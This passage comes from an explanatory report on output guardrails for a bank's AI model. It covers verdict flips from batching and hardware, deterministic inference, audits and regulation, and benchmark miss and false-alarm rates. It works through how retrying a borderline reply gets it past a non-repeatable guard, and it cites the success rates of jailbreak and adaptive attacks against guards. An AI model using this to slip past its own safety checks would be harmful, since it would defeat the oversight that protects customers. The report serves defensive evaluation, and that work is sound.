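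The bank therefore has some control over its flip rate. More verdicts will flip if it sets the threshold near the scores that many replies get. A band for human review makes flips between allowed and blocked less likely. TypeSafe's published recipe for Jev, for example, sends replies with probabilities from 0.35 up to 0.70 to a person. A reply's probability would have to change by at least 0.35 to take it from allowed to blocked, and smaller changes can only move it in or out of the review queue.

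A provider can also change the model, or the hardware and software that run it, without changing the model's name. In Suzuki's study, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered each request the same way in all five runs on one day and in all five on the next. But the answers differed between the two days for one request through one Google service and for two through the other, so a bank that tested the model on only one day would have missed the inconsistency. Nobody outside Google can tell what caused it.

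Surrounding text can also change a verdict. It should when the reply's meaning depends on that text, as with "Yes, that would suit you", but not when the added text is irrelevant. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tests for such changes in assistants that look up documents before they answer. It gives each guard the same reply twice, once with the user's question alone and once with the question plus the retrieved documents, and counts how often the verdict differs.

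The wording of the policy matters too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) separates this effect from ordinary noise by subtraction:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording the policy − flip rate on identical reruns

Without the subtraction, a noisy judge would look sensitive to wording. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that none of Jev's decisions changed across 96 repeated requests, but 4 of 48 changed when the researchers paraphrased the judging instructions. That is an excess of about 8 percentage points, from a small sample. A minor edit to the bank's description of investment advice may therefore change more verdicts than months of server noise.

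### Why a rule's verdict changes

A rule can also give different verdicts on what looks like the same output. This usually happens because someone edited the rule, for instance by adding a phrase to the list or raising the refund limit.

Two texts can look identical on screen but contain different characters. The gaps in a card number, for example, may be ordinary spaces or the "non-breaking" spaces that web pages use to keep a line together. A guard can convert such variants to one standard form before it applies the pattern, a step called normalisation. If one part of the bank's system does this and another doesn't, the same number can get two verdicts.

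The same pattern can also match different text in different programming languages. The symbol `\d` stands for a digit. In Python it normally matches digits from many scripts, including Arabic, but in JavaScript it matches only 0 to 9. A card number in Arabic digits could therefore match the bank's pattern on a Python server but not in a customer's browser, where the pattern runs in JavaScript.

A rule that looks something up can give a different verdict on the same output when the stored data changes. The refund guard blocks an $80 refund at 10:00 and allows it at 10:05 because an employee approved it in between, which is what the bank wants. The bank would not want the guard to block a refund that someone had just approved because its copy of the approvals database was a few seconds out of date. Suzuki found a subtler case in Elasticsearch, a widely used search program. Adding a document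 and then deleting it changed how the program ranked the other documents, because it retains deleted ones for a time. A guard that searches for the relevant passage of a policy could get a different passage for that reason.

The bank can investigate all of these causes. A developer who has the exact text, the rule and software versions, and the data that the rule looked up can rerun the check and get the original verdict. With a hosted model, the bank has no way to find out how many other customers' requests shared a batch with its own.

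### How often verdicts change in practice

Li and colleagues ran the test closest to the bank's situation. They tested guards on two tasks, spotting harmful requests to an assistant and spotting phishing emails, using 200 ordinary inputs for each task, half harmful and half harmless. They sent each input to each guard three times without changing it and compared the second and third verdicts with the first, which gives 400 comparisons per guard and task.

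| Guard | Flip rate, harmful requests | Flip rate, phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1.0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.6% | 1.5% |

The last five are LLM judges. Li and colleagues report flip rates of 4.0 to 8.6% for these judges in their summary, but rates as low as 1.5% on phishing in their detailed results. On harmful requests, some of the flips may be only between "review" and "block", because the guards could choose among four actions. A result of no flips in 400 comparisons is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.75%, or rather higher, since the 400 comparisons came from only 200 inputs.

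Jev also rarely changed its verdict in the 96 repeats from *JEV-as-a-Judge* and in the repeat run that Tang and Zheng cite. It is less certain whether other decision models are as stable. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) sent 50 items twice to five decision models, including Jev, with caching off so that each model answered afresh. Jev and three others made the same choice every time. The fifth, d1-ultra, changed 2 of the 47 choices that could be compared.

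The probabilities varied more than the choices did. When a request was repeated, pplx-decider always returned exactly the same probabilities, while d1-ultra never did, and its probabilities moved by 0.039 on average. Jev's moved by 0.014 on average and by 0.07 at most. A bank whose threshold is close to many of the scores would see more flips than these choices suggest. The models also had to pick the better of two answers, which isn't a safety judgement. The test can't show that decision models are steadier than LLM judges, because Subramanian didn't repeat the judges' runs.

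*Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models used as judges changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated requests at temperature 0 or added a random string. That roughly matches the result from Li and colleagues. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a higher average flip rate, about 14%, for two LLM judges that compared pairs of answers to 29 questions. The rate varied a lot between questions. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, reached 56% on one reasoning question.

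Suzuki's study is the broadest comparison of commercial services, although it concerns documents about medical devices. Each of the 14 deployments received 70 requests, each sent five times a day on two days. For each request, the model had to judge whether a set of documents met a requirement, answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote its evidence. Twelve deployments changed their answer to at least one request. On the first day, deployments changed their answers to between 0 and 18 of the 70 requests. Five identical answers are only weak evidence that a deployment will always answer a given request the same way, because they rule out only a chance of change above 45%.

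Claude Opus 5.5 was asked five times whether a study had tested at least two blood glucose meters with ten measurements each. In one run it cited a study that used ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In the next it cited a different study in the same document and answered "Not satisfied". In the other three it answered "Cannot determine". Across all 70 requests, this deployment changed its answer on 11 and the passages it cited on 23. If the bank gives customers the judge's explanation for a blocked reply, the explanation will probably vary more than the verdict.

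*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports 81% agreement over ten runs. In each run, a model wrote a new program and then repaired it. Two rule-based scanners counted the remaining faults, and fixed rules turned the count into a verdict. Because the guard's input changed every time, the other 19% is not a flip rate, and the variation presumably came from the code. The same thing will happen at the bank, where two customers can ask the same question and get different replies, and a perfectly repeatable guard may block only one of them.

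### What repeatable inference costs

If the batch size changes the order of the sums, the obvious remedy is to use the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published software that does this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, built on that software. vLLM, another such program, has a similar mode.

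Suzuki tested the remedy by switching it on and off. Eight senders submitted the 70 requests at the same time to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on a single graphics chip. With the fixed order, every output exactly matched the output from handling requests one at a time. Without it, the text varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the answer varied on 5. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that batching causes flips. The run took 18% longer with the fixed order.

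Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown, using SGLang and a smaller model. The repeatable mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second across eight workloads, because the chip can no longer split each sum in whichever way is fastest. The mode also applies to the whole batch. With 11 requests in progress, the server produced 931 tokens per second, but this fell to 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all 11 then had to use the slower method.

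LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, produced 911 tokens per second in the same situation. It handles a request that needs a repeatable answer in three steps:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens in the normal, fast way.
2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a block of fixed size. The chip always splits the sums for that size of block in the same way.
3. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps everything up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second version and continues from there.

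The check takes little time because a model can process existing tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. In the worst workload, with repeatability required for every request, the server had to redo 11% of its tokens. LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in seven of the eight workloads, and 6% slower in the other.

A guard that writes no text may not need any of this. LLM-42 makes the reading stage repeatable just by not batching different requests together arbitrarily, and a classifier has only that stage. The bank could run a small classifier on its own machine and give it one reply at a time. That should be enough to get the same score each time, though it would use the chip less efficiently. Li and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on their own hardware, which may be part of the reason its verdicts never flipped.

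The guarantee holds only on the same equipment. When Suzuki ran the same model with the same settings on a different Nvidia chip, 30 of 650 answers to identical prompts changed. That is 4.6%, about the same rate at which some LLM judges change their verdicts when a prompt is simply repeated. Changing how much text the server processes at once also changed a few answers when several requests arrived together, even with the fixed order of addition turned on. The bank would have to record the chip and server settings along with the model's name. It would also need a model it can run itself, because customers of a closed commercial service can't choose the order in which the provider adds numbers.

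A simpler way to get the same verdict twice is to store it. The guard can save each verdict with a hash of the exact input and return that verdict when the same input appears again. This works with any model. But a reply that differs by even a comma needs a new check, which may give a different verdict, and the guard will keep returning a wrong verdict until someone deletes it.

### Trying again until the guard says yes

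Suppose the assistant writes a reply that is borderline investment advice, and the guard allows it on 5% of runs, independently each time. The probability that it passes at least once in *n* tries is

1 − 0.95^n

This is 64% for 20 tries and 99.4% for 100. A repeatable guard gives the same reply the same verdict on all 100 tries.

Two guards with the same miss rate can therefore let through very different numbers of violating outputs when outputs are retried. For example, a random guard and a repeatable guard might each miss 5% of 1,000 violating outputs. The random guard gives every output a 5% chance of passing on each try, while the repeatable guard always allows the same 50 and blocks the other 950. If each output gets one try, about 50 pass each guard. If each gets 20 tries, about 640 pass the random guard at least once, but still only 50 pass the repeatable one.

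A weakness of the repeatable guard is that once an attacker finds one of the 50 outputs it misses, that output will pass every time until the bank fixes the guard. The same output would pass the random guard one time in 20.

Putting an average flip rate straight into the formula would be a mistake, because the same average can describe different patterns. A flip rate of 1% could mean that every output has a small chance of getting a different verdict, or that 2% of outputs pass half the time and the rest never change. An output that passes half the time has a 75% chance of passing at least once in two tries. The uneven results in *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggest that real judges are closer to the second pattern, which concentrates the risk in borderline cases.

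A guard is more likely to see exact repeats when it checks actions than when it checks replies. A customer can't resubmit the assistant's reply. She can only repeat her question, and the assistant will probably answer in slightly different words, which even a repeatable classifier could misjudge. But an agent that proposes a refund, gets blocked and proposes it again sends the guard the same short record each time. Hong and colleagues found that agents completed more tasks when a guard blocked them and explained why, so banning second attempts would probably reduce the number of tasks they complete. The bank could instead store the verdict on each action, or limit the number of attempts.

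A system can also run the guard several times and take the majority verdict. If three runs are independent and each allows the borderline reply 5% of the time, the majority allows it only 0.7% of the time, and the chance of a pass within 20 tries falls from 64% to about 14%. This requires three times as many guard runs, and it helps only with outputs that the guard usually gets right. If the guard allows a violating reply 70% of the time, a majority vote of three will allow it 78% of the time.

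### Tests, audits and appeals

Repeatability is most useful when the bank changes a guard. Suppose it keeps 1,000 old replies as a test set and rewrites the instructions for its LLM judge. With a flip rate of 5%, about 50 verdicts would differ even with the old instructions. If the rewrite itself changes 20 verdicts, the bank may notice a higher total, but it can't tell which 20 the rewrite changed without running the test set many times. With a repeatable guard, every difference comes from the change, and an employee can read all 20.

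A good log provides much of the evidence needed for audits and appeals. If a customer complains that the bank withheld an answer about fees, the bank needs a record of what the guard did at the time, including the reply, the context, the score, the threshold, the versions of the rule and the model, and the time. Running the guard again is a poor substitute, because a different verdict today could mean either that the model has changed or that the first verdict was a fluke.

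A log can't show that the guard would still decide the same way. Suzuki points out that stored outputs also don't show which later changes would have altered them, whereas a repeatable system can regenerate the record for comparison. A log alone also can't prove which model produced the verdict. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes combining tamper-evident logs with replay, in which an auditor reruns the recorded inputs and checks whether the results differ by more than the declared model's normal variation. Swapping in another model is easier to hide when the declared model's outputs vary more, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in repeatability among nine models.

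Version pinning means asking the provider for a specific version of a model instead of the latest. It's worth doing because it protects against announced updates, but it doesn't keep the batch size or hardware constant. Suzuki found that one pinned model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its text on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service but on only 2 through Amazon's. Providers also retire old versions, often with a few months' notice, while some records must be kept much longer. Makers of medical devices in the EU, for example, must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years.

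The bank owes the customer a correct decision on appeal, so someone has to read the reply. A log or a rerun is not enough, because a repeatable guard, such as the bank's phrase list, can give the same wrong verdict every time.

### What official guidance asks for

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, comes close to requiring repeatability for some controls. Its 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications advises developers not to leave critical controls, such as checks on who may do what, to a language model, because those controls should be deterministic and auditable. It also recommends human approval for high-risk actions. The bank's refund rule follows both recommendations, but an LLM judge that decided whether a refund needed approval would not, however well the bank logged its verdicts.

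Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Zhou also cites Article 43, on assessing whether a system conforms to the law, and Article 72, on monitoring it once it is on the market. High-risk systems must also perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but this doesn't require them to return identical outputs. A chat assistant that answers questions and refunds small sums probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but a system that assesses whether people qualify for credit generally is.

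Medical regulators have considered the question in more detail. Suzuki's review found no regulation that requires outputs to be identical character for character. The US Food and Drug Administration and its Japanese counterpart published papers in 2026 that list reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate in devices that use generative AI. The strictest text is a draft annex to the EU's rules on manufacturing medicines. It covers only models with a deterministic output and excludes LLMs from critical uses, although its drafting group has since discussed allowing them where the risk is acceptable.

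## How much does each kind miss?

A guard can return the same verdict every time it checks a given output, keep complete logs, and still miss half of the violations. Anyone choosing a guard therefore needs to know its miss rate and false-alarm rate, but these figures are hard to find for rule-based guards. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compared more than a dozen, but all of them were trained models.

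People who write rules may feel less need to test them because they can read the conditions. That is reasonable for a refund limit, where the condition is practically the policy, but much less so for a rule that searches text.

### Why rules miss

A text rule misses a violation either because nobody listed the form the violation takes or because what the policy prohibits has no fixed form. Scanners for leaked credentials, such as passwords and access keys, have both problems.

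Long-term access keys for Amazon's cloud service have a 20-character ID that starts with AKIA. A scanner that looks for this pattern can catch these IDs reliably and will rarely match anything else. If another company introduces keys with a new prefix, the scanner misses them all until someone adds that prefix, which takes a few minutes.

A password can be almost any string, so nobody can list the forms it might take. Scanners often look for strings that seem random instead, and measure this by entropy:

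H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character *i*. A string of 20 different characters has an entropy of 4.3 bits per character, while the password "summer2026" has 2.9. A scanner with a cut-off of 4 would catch the 20-character string but miss the password. It would miss every ten-character password, because no string that short can exceed 3.3. Lowering the cut-off enough to catch "summer2026" would make the scanner also flag the word "customers", which scores slightly higher.

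Patterns also catch some kinds of personal data better than others. A pattern can describe the form of an email address but not that of a name, and a list of first names would match "Will" and "grace" in "Will the grace period end on Friday?" Harmful text is the hardest to catch with keyword lists, because harm depends so much on meaning. "I know where your daughter goes to school" can be a threat, although it contains no word that would be on such a list.

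Sometimes the bank can estimate a rule's errors without testing it. Suppose 100 of its million replies contain a card number and 50,000 contain a 16-digit transaction number. The card-number rule blocks all 100 violations, along with about 5,000 permitted replies whose transaction numbers pass the Luhn test by chance. Its miss rate is zero and its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but only 2% of its blocks are correct. The bank could fix this by shortening its transaction numbers to 12 digits, which the pattern doesn't match.

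One published measurement, Wizwand's *Safety Guardrail Classification on 630-scenario real-world benchmark (independent set)*, seems to cover rules. It includes results for AgentTrust, a guard for the actions of AI agents. Without its optional LLM judge, AgentTrust appears to work mainly by written rules. It missed 6.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 2.1% of permitted actions. The language model DeepSeek-V3, judging the same scenarios, missed 1.7% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. If the figures are right, good rules can come fairly close to a large model on agent actions. But Wizwand only republishes results, and these probably come from AgentTrust's own developers.

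### What classifiers miss in model replies

Most tests of classifiers use prompts, but an output guard has to judge replies. Wang and colleagues tested three guards on the replies that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, gave to jailbreak attempts. Six of their nine sets of attempts used the same prompts for every guard, so we can estimate roughly how many harmful replies each guard missed. The table converts the percentages for the three largest of these sets into counts.

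| Jailbreak attempts | Harmful replies with no guard | Left with Llama Guard | Left with WildGuard | Left with GuardReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 collected online | 78 | 61 | 20 | 23 |
| 600 in longer conversations | 136 | 134 | 89 | 64 |
| 315 in Bengali | 14 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 228 | 208 | 120 | 94 |

The totals imply miss rates of about 91% for Llama Guard, 53% for WildGuard and 41% for GuardReasoner. These are rough estimates, because Llama 3 may have answered some prompts differently from run to run. The Llama Guard tested was also an early version, built on Llama 2. Replies counted as harmful only if GPT-4o gave them its top score of 5, so the guards were missing replies rated among the most harmful.

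*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) tested decision models on 100 logs of an apartment-leasing agent's conversations and actions, which people had marked as passing or failing. A failure could be a botched booking or a missed handoff to a human, so the test measures quality more than safety. Saha wanted a model that missed no more than one failure in five and whose flags were correct at least 80% of the time. Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's Decisions API could meet both targets at some threshold, but Jev, Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash could not.

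Results reported by a guardrail's own developers call for more caution. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) introduces ResponseGuard, a small classifier that classifies responses without writing out any reasoning. Its developers report an average score of 77.31 for detecting harmful responses, against 77.14 and 76.56 for two versions of a guard that reasons first. ResponseGuard scored higher on the two largest sets of text responses, which contain about two thirds of the text samples, while the reasoning guards scored slightly higher on three smaller sets. Because larger sets count for more in the average, a different mix of data could easily reverse ResponseGuard's 0.17-point lead.

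Red Hat has a commercial interest in its comparison too. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Red Hat supplies some of the guards tested, and one of Cyril's co-authors, Misiura, also co-wrote the paper on the company's guardrail software. The comparison may still be right, but people usually know how to get the best out of their own product, so a bank deciding between the two should run both on its own replies.

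### Strict guards and lenient guards

Harsh and colleagues at the AI company Domyn ran a much larger comparison, using 79,331 English texts, none of them model replies. Of these, 43,393 count as unsafe. They report what share of the unsafe texts each guard caught and what share of its flags were correct. Those two figures determine the false-alarm rate. For example, Qwen Guard caught about 36,400 unsafe texts and 69% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged about 16,500 of the 35,938 safe texts.

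| Guard | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 16% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 23% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 26% | 33% |
| Granite Guardian | 31% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma | 55% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 75% | 7% |

(A chart in the paper gives higher false-alarm rates for several guards, but its numbers don't fit the accuracy figures that the paper also reports.)

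Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by how much they catch, because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Qwen Guard comes first, and they describe the guards near the bottom as dangerously conservative. The false-alarm rates make this ranking less convincing, because Qwen Guard leads mostly by flagging more of everything, including proper replies. A bank would soon switch off a guard that blocked 46% of its proper replies.

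They also found no significant relationship between size and the share of unsafe texts caught across all 14 guards, which include Qwen Guard, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers set in training), and GPT-OSS Safeguard, with 20 billion. But here too, a large guard may have a low catch rate because it is more lenient, not because it is worse at telling safe texts from unsafe ones.

EthicalEye did worse than Nemotron Safety on both measures, missing 40% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagging 36% of the safe ones.

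### Moving the threshold

A guard's strictness is partly a setting. Suppose the bank's advice classifier gives these scores to ten replies that violate the policy and ten that don't:

| Replies | Scores |
|---|---|
| Violating | 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.83, 0.76, 0.64, 0.55, 0.41, 0.28, 0.12 |
| Permitted | 0.81, 0.58, 0.46, 0.33, 0.27, 0.19, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 |

The classifier's errors depend on where the bank puts the threshold.

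| Threshold | Violations missed | Permitted replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed violations, because one permitted reply scores 0.81 and one violating reply scores 0.12. Only a better classifier or a clearer policy could separate the two replies.

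Qwen Guard shows the same trade-off on a real test. It sorts texts into "safe", "unsafe" and "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have raised the guard's miss rate from 16% to 53%, lowered its false-alarm rate from 46% to about 7%, and moved it from first place to tenth. A developer who wants fewer false alarms can count "controversial" as safe by changing one line of code.

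Many developers never choose a threshold. Saha found people using the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. A model that scored every failure 0.40 and every pass 0.10 would separate them perfectly but miss every failure at the default threshold. Saha recommends choosing the threshold on one part of the labelled data and measuring the errors on the rest.

Tuning a guard's threshold on the test data inflates its score. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes an open guard for model replies, reports that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised the guard's average score by about three points. The paper uses one threshold throughout because an operator can't know which benchmark a request in service will resemble.

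If the bank can put a price on each kind of error, it can calculate a threshold. Blocking is cheaper on average when the probability of a violation is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs the bank $1 and a miss costs $500, the threshold for blocking is a probability of 1/501, or about 0.2%. The formula needs a true probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one, so this low threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the bank should block nearly everything.

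Suppose the classifier's developers trained it on data in which half of the replies were violations, and that its scores are accurate probabilities for such data. The score of 0.83 for the sentence about the equity fund is equivalent to odds of about 5 to 1. Only one reply in 1,000 in the bank's traffic is a violation, and dividing the odds by 999 to account for this gives a probability of about 0.5%. This is still above the 0.2% threshold, so the bank should block the reply. On the classifier's own scale, that threshold is a score of about 0.67.

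### Alarming words in harmless text

Like the bank's phrase list, trained models can block a harmless text because of the words in it.

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) tested guards on questions to a legal and compliance service in China. The test contained 238 legitimate questions and 369 violations, all in Chinese. Many of the legitimate questions contained alarming terms. One asked whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms would be a crime under a particular article of the criminal law.

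| Guard | Legitimate questions flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Laya, without training on the task | 85 of 238 (36%) | 57 of 369 (15%) |
| CLM-8B, without training on the task | 215 of 238 (90%) | 2 of 369 (0.5%) |
| Classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the task | 14 of 238 (6%) | 14 of 369 (4%) |
| Laya, trained on the task | 1 of 238 (0.4%) | 6 of 369 (2%) |

Laya and CLM-8B are decision models, and the first two rows show their results when they were given only a written instruction. The untrained Laya raised many more false alarms when Chen added criminal-law terms to neutral questions. Its scores stayed high when he kept those terms and varied the phrases that marked the text as a question. It was evidently reacting to individual words, much as a keyword list would.

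The word-frequency classifier is the closest thing in the test to a keyword list, although it learned how much weight to give each word. It did better than either untrained decision model, which suggests that a few thousand relevant examples can matter more than a sophisticated model. Training on the task reduced Laya's false alarms from 85 to 1. Chen built both the trained guard and the benchmark, so an independent test might well show worse results. The test also used customers' questions, whereas an output guard would check the bank assistant's replies.

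Wang and colleagues found similar errors in English. They gave several guards 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the worst guard, SelfDefend, flagged 22.1% of them. On 805 ordinary instructions, no guard wrongly flagged more than 8.3%. A bank that tested a guard only on ordinary questions could therefore underestimate how often it would flag customers who ask about fraud, debt or a relative's death.

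### Other languages and subjects

Guards usually learn mostly from English examples. When screening prompts, WildGuard allowed 3.3% of the jailbreak attempts that Wang and colleagues took from online collections, but 79.7% of the 315 attempts in Bengali. GuardReasoner allowed 0.9% and 34.9%, respectively. The two sets contained different prompts, so language may not explain the whole gap. *HaloGuard 2.0* makes a cleaner comparison for replies by using the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages.

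Language affects some rules much more than others. The bank's card-number rule works as well in a Bengali reply as in an English one if it recognises Bengali digits, but an English list of forbidden phrases would catch nothing in Bengali.

A guard can also do well on one subject and badly on another. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, EthicalEye missed 8% of profanity but 81% of violent content. On average, the 14 guards missed about 22% of texts on suicide and self-harm, and 57% of threats.

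Chen tested the guard Laya on 2,100 general safety questions before and after its training on legal and compliance questions. Its accuracy on the general questions fell from 60% to 57%. On questions about offensive language it fell from 55% to 47%, presumably because the new examples were all formal. When Chen mixed 458 general examples into the training, overall accuracy rose to 65%.

However, 1,406 of the 2,100 questions were safe, so a guard that allowed everything would have been right 67% of the time, which is better than any version of Laya. Chen's counts imply that even the best version missed about two thirds of the unsafe questions. Chen created the safe and unsafe texts from multiple-choice questions meant for testing chat models, so they may be a poor test of a guard. Even so, the result is a reason for banks to be cautious about reusing an advice classifier for another policy.

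### Whose policy is the guard enforcing?

Harsh and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 19% of the harm they call explicit and 83% of the harm they call implicit. The 83% matches its average miss rate for harassment, profanity and threats, and it missed 88% of the profanity. Llama Guard's published list of 14 hazards doesn't include swearing, so it was probably applying its own policy when the test recorded those misses. Harsh and colleagues suggest that it relies on keywords, but swear words are about the easiest thing for a keyword list to catch.

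The bank would have the same difficulty with any ready-made guard. One of NVIDIA's guards has an "Unauthorized Advice" category, which sounds close to the bank's investment-advice policy, but none of the eight categories in the test by Harsh and colleagues covers that kind of advice. The bank can therefore learn almost nothing from the guard's overall score about how the guard would handle the sentence about the equity fund.

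Some guards accept a written policy with each request, so their results depend on who writes it. Artificial Analysis, which partnered with NVIDIA on its comparison, wrote one broad policy for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models and similar instructions for two other guards. Its instruction for ShieldGemma covered more than the four kinds of harm that Google advertises for that model. A low score could therefore reflect the policy text as much as the model.

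The wording of a guard's question can matter a great deal. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* describes an engineer's test of Jev as a guard on computer commands. Splitting one vague question into several specific ones and combining the answers in code cut false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8%. The engineer wrote the 130 test commands by hand, and the improvement amounts to at most 16 of them. Tech Trenches gives no miss rate for either version. The bank could similarly ask separately whether a reply names a product, whether it refers to the customer's circumstances and whether it recommends an action.

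The software around a model can change its results even more. In the figures Wizwand collects, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 3.2% of permitted actions when it worked directly as a judge. Inside NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the same model missed no violations but flagged 98.4% of permitted actions. NeMo Guardrails would rank first on miss rate alone.

### Who labelled the data?

A miss is a disagreement between a guard and a label, and sometimes the label is wrong. About 85% of the texts in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, including every safe one, come from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts. The labels for these texts come from Perspective, a trained classifier that scores toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5, so a guard does well on these texts by agreeing with Perspective.

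Moving that cut-off changes the measured miss rates even though the guardrails' verdicts stay the same. Qwen Guard's miss rate was 29% with a cut-off of 0.3, 16% with 0.5 and 8% with 0.7. On the 11,553 texts that people had labelled, its miss rate was 5%. WildGuard missed 33% of the texts that Perspective labelled unsafe and 7% of those that people labelled unsafe. The human-labelled texts may be easier to classify, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the headline miss rates.

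Human labels need checking as well. In Chen's study, two people labelled each question independently and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The bank should check its compliance officers' labels in a similar way, because if the officers often disagree about what counts as personal advice, no guard's decisions can match all of their labels.

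Labeling errors distort measured miss rates most when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 replies, 10 of which break a rule against giving investment advice. If they mark all 10 correctly but also wrongly mark 1% of the others as violations, they will record about 110 violations. A guard that made no mistakes would appear to miss about 100 of them, a miss rate of 91%.

### Does the test resemble real traffic?

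Unsafe texts make up 55% of the data that Harsh and colleagues used. In five of the six English benchmarks for *HaloGuard 2.0*, the share ranges from 17% to 55%. ToxicChat, one of the sets that Artificial Analysis used, consists of real prompts to a public chatbot. Only about 7% of them are toxic, which is still 70 times the bank's invented base rate.

The mix of violations and harmless text in a test doesn't by itself change the miss rate, which counts only violations, but those violations may be more blatant than the ones in real traffic. Averaging across datasets can also distort results. Artificial Analysis weights its three datasets equally, so each of the 450 prompts in the smallest one counts about 11 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt. The smallest set was written to provoke false alarms, so it is useful for exposing them but doesn't resemble ordinary traffic.

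A guard will also look better than it is if its training data contained the test examples. Chen found 28 violations that appeared in both his training and test files and removed them before calculating the main results. Outsiders can't check for this overlap in a commercial guard whose training data is secret. The bank can avoid the problem by testing on its own recent replies, which no outside developer has seen.

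Developers also change test sets over time. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* treats two guardrail scores as comparable only if the test conditions match, including the revision of the dataset. By that standard, the bank shouldn't compare Llama Guard's 67% from one study with WildGuard's 53% from another.

Both rules and classifiers miss more when people deliberately look for gaps. A determined person can learn from each refusal, whereas a benchmark only tests a fixed list. In the hardest test by Wang and colleagues, which used attacks that adapted to the system, more than 90% of attempts succeeded against most of the guards. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic is therefore a reasonable guide to how often a guard will miss accidental problems, but a poor guide to how often it will miss deliberate attacks.

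### How large was the sample?

A guard that misses nothing in a small test may still miss a good deal in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent violations is

(1 − m)^n

If a guardrail misses 1% of violations, the chance that it catches all 300 in a test is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A guardrail that catches all 300 could therefore still have a true miss rate of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When a test finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of violations tested.

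Only violations count towards the miss rate. Dynamo AI's *How to Evaluate Guardrails* recommends testing on at least 100 samples. If half of them are violations and the guard catches all 50, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. Testing on 300 rewordings of the same ten sentences gives little more information than testing on the original ten.

Once a guard misses something, the range of plausible miss rates is wider than many reports imply. The trained version of Laya missed 6 of 369 violations, or 1.6%, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.7% to 3.5%. It raised one false alarm on 238 legitimate questions, which Chen reports is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.3%.

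The bank will have trouble finding enough violations. At a base rate of 0.1%, officers would have to read about 300,000 random replies to find 300 violations, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes per reply.

Spot checks of allowed replies take less work, but even a check that finds no violations can leave the miss rate very uncertain. Suppose the bank's classifier blocks 900 violations in a month and allows 989,110 replies. An officer reads 1,000 randomly chosen allowed replies and finds no investment advice. By the same approximation, up to 0.3% of the allowed replies, or nearly 3,000, could still be violations. The classifier's miss rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 77%.

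The officer would find more violations by concentrating on allowed replies with scores just below the threshold. The bank can still estimate the total if it records how likely each reply was to be chosen and weights the results accordingly. The officer should also read some low-scoring replies, because a classifier gives low scores to kinds of advice it doesn't recognise.

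## When does the verdict arrive, and what has already happened by then?

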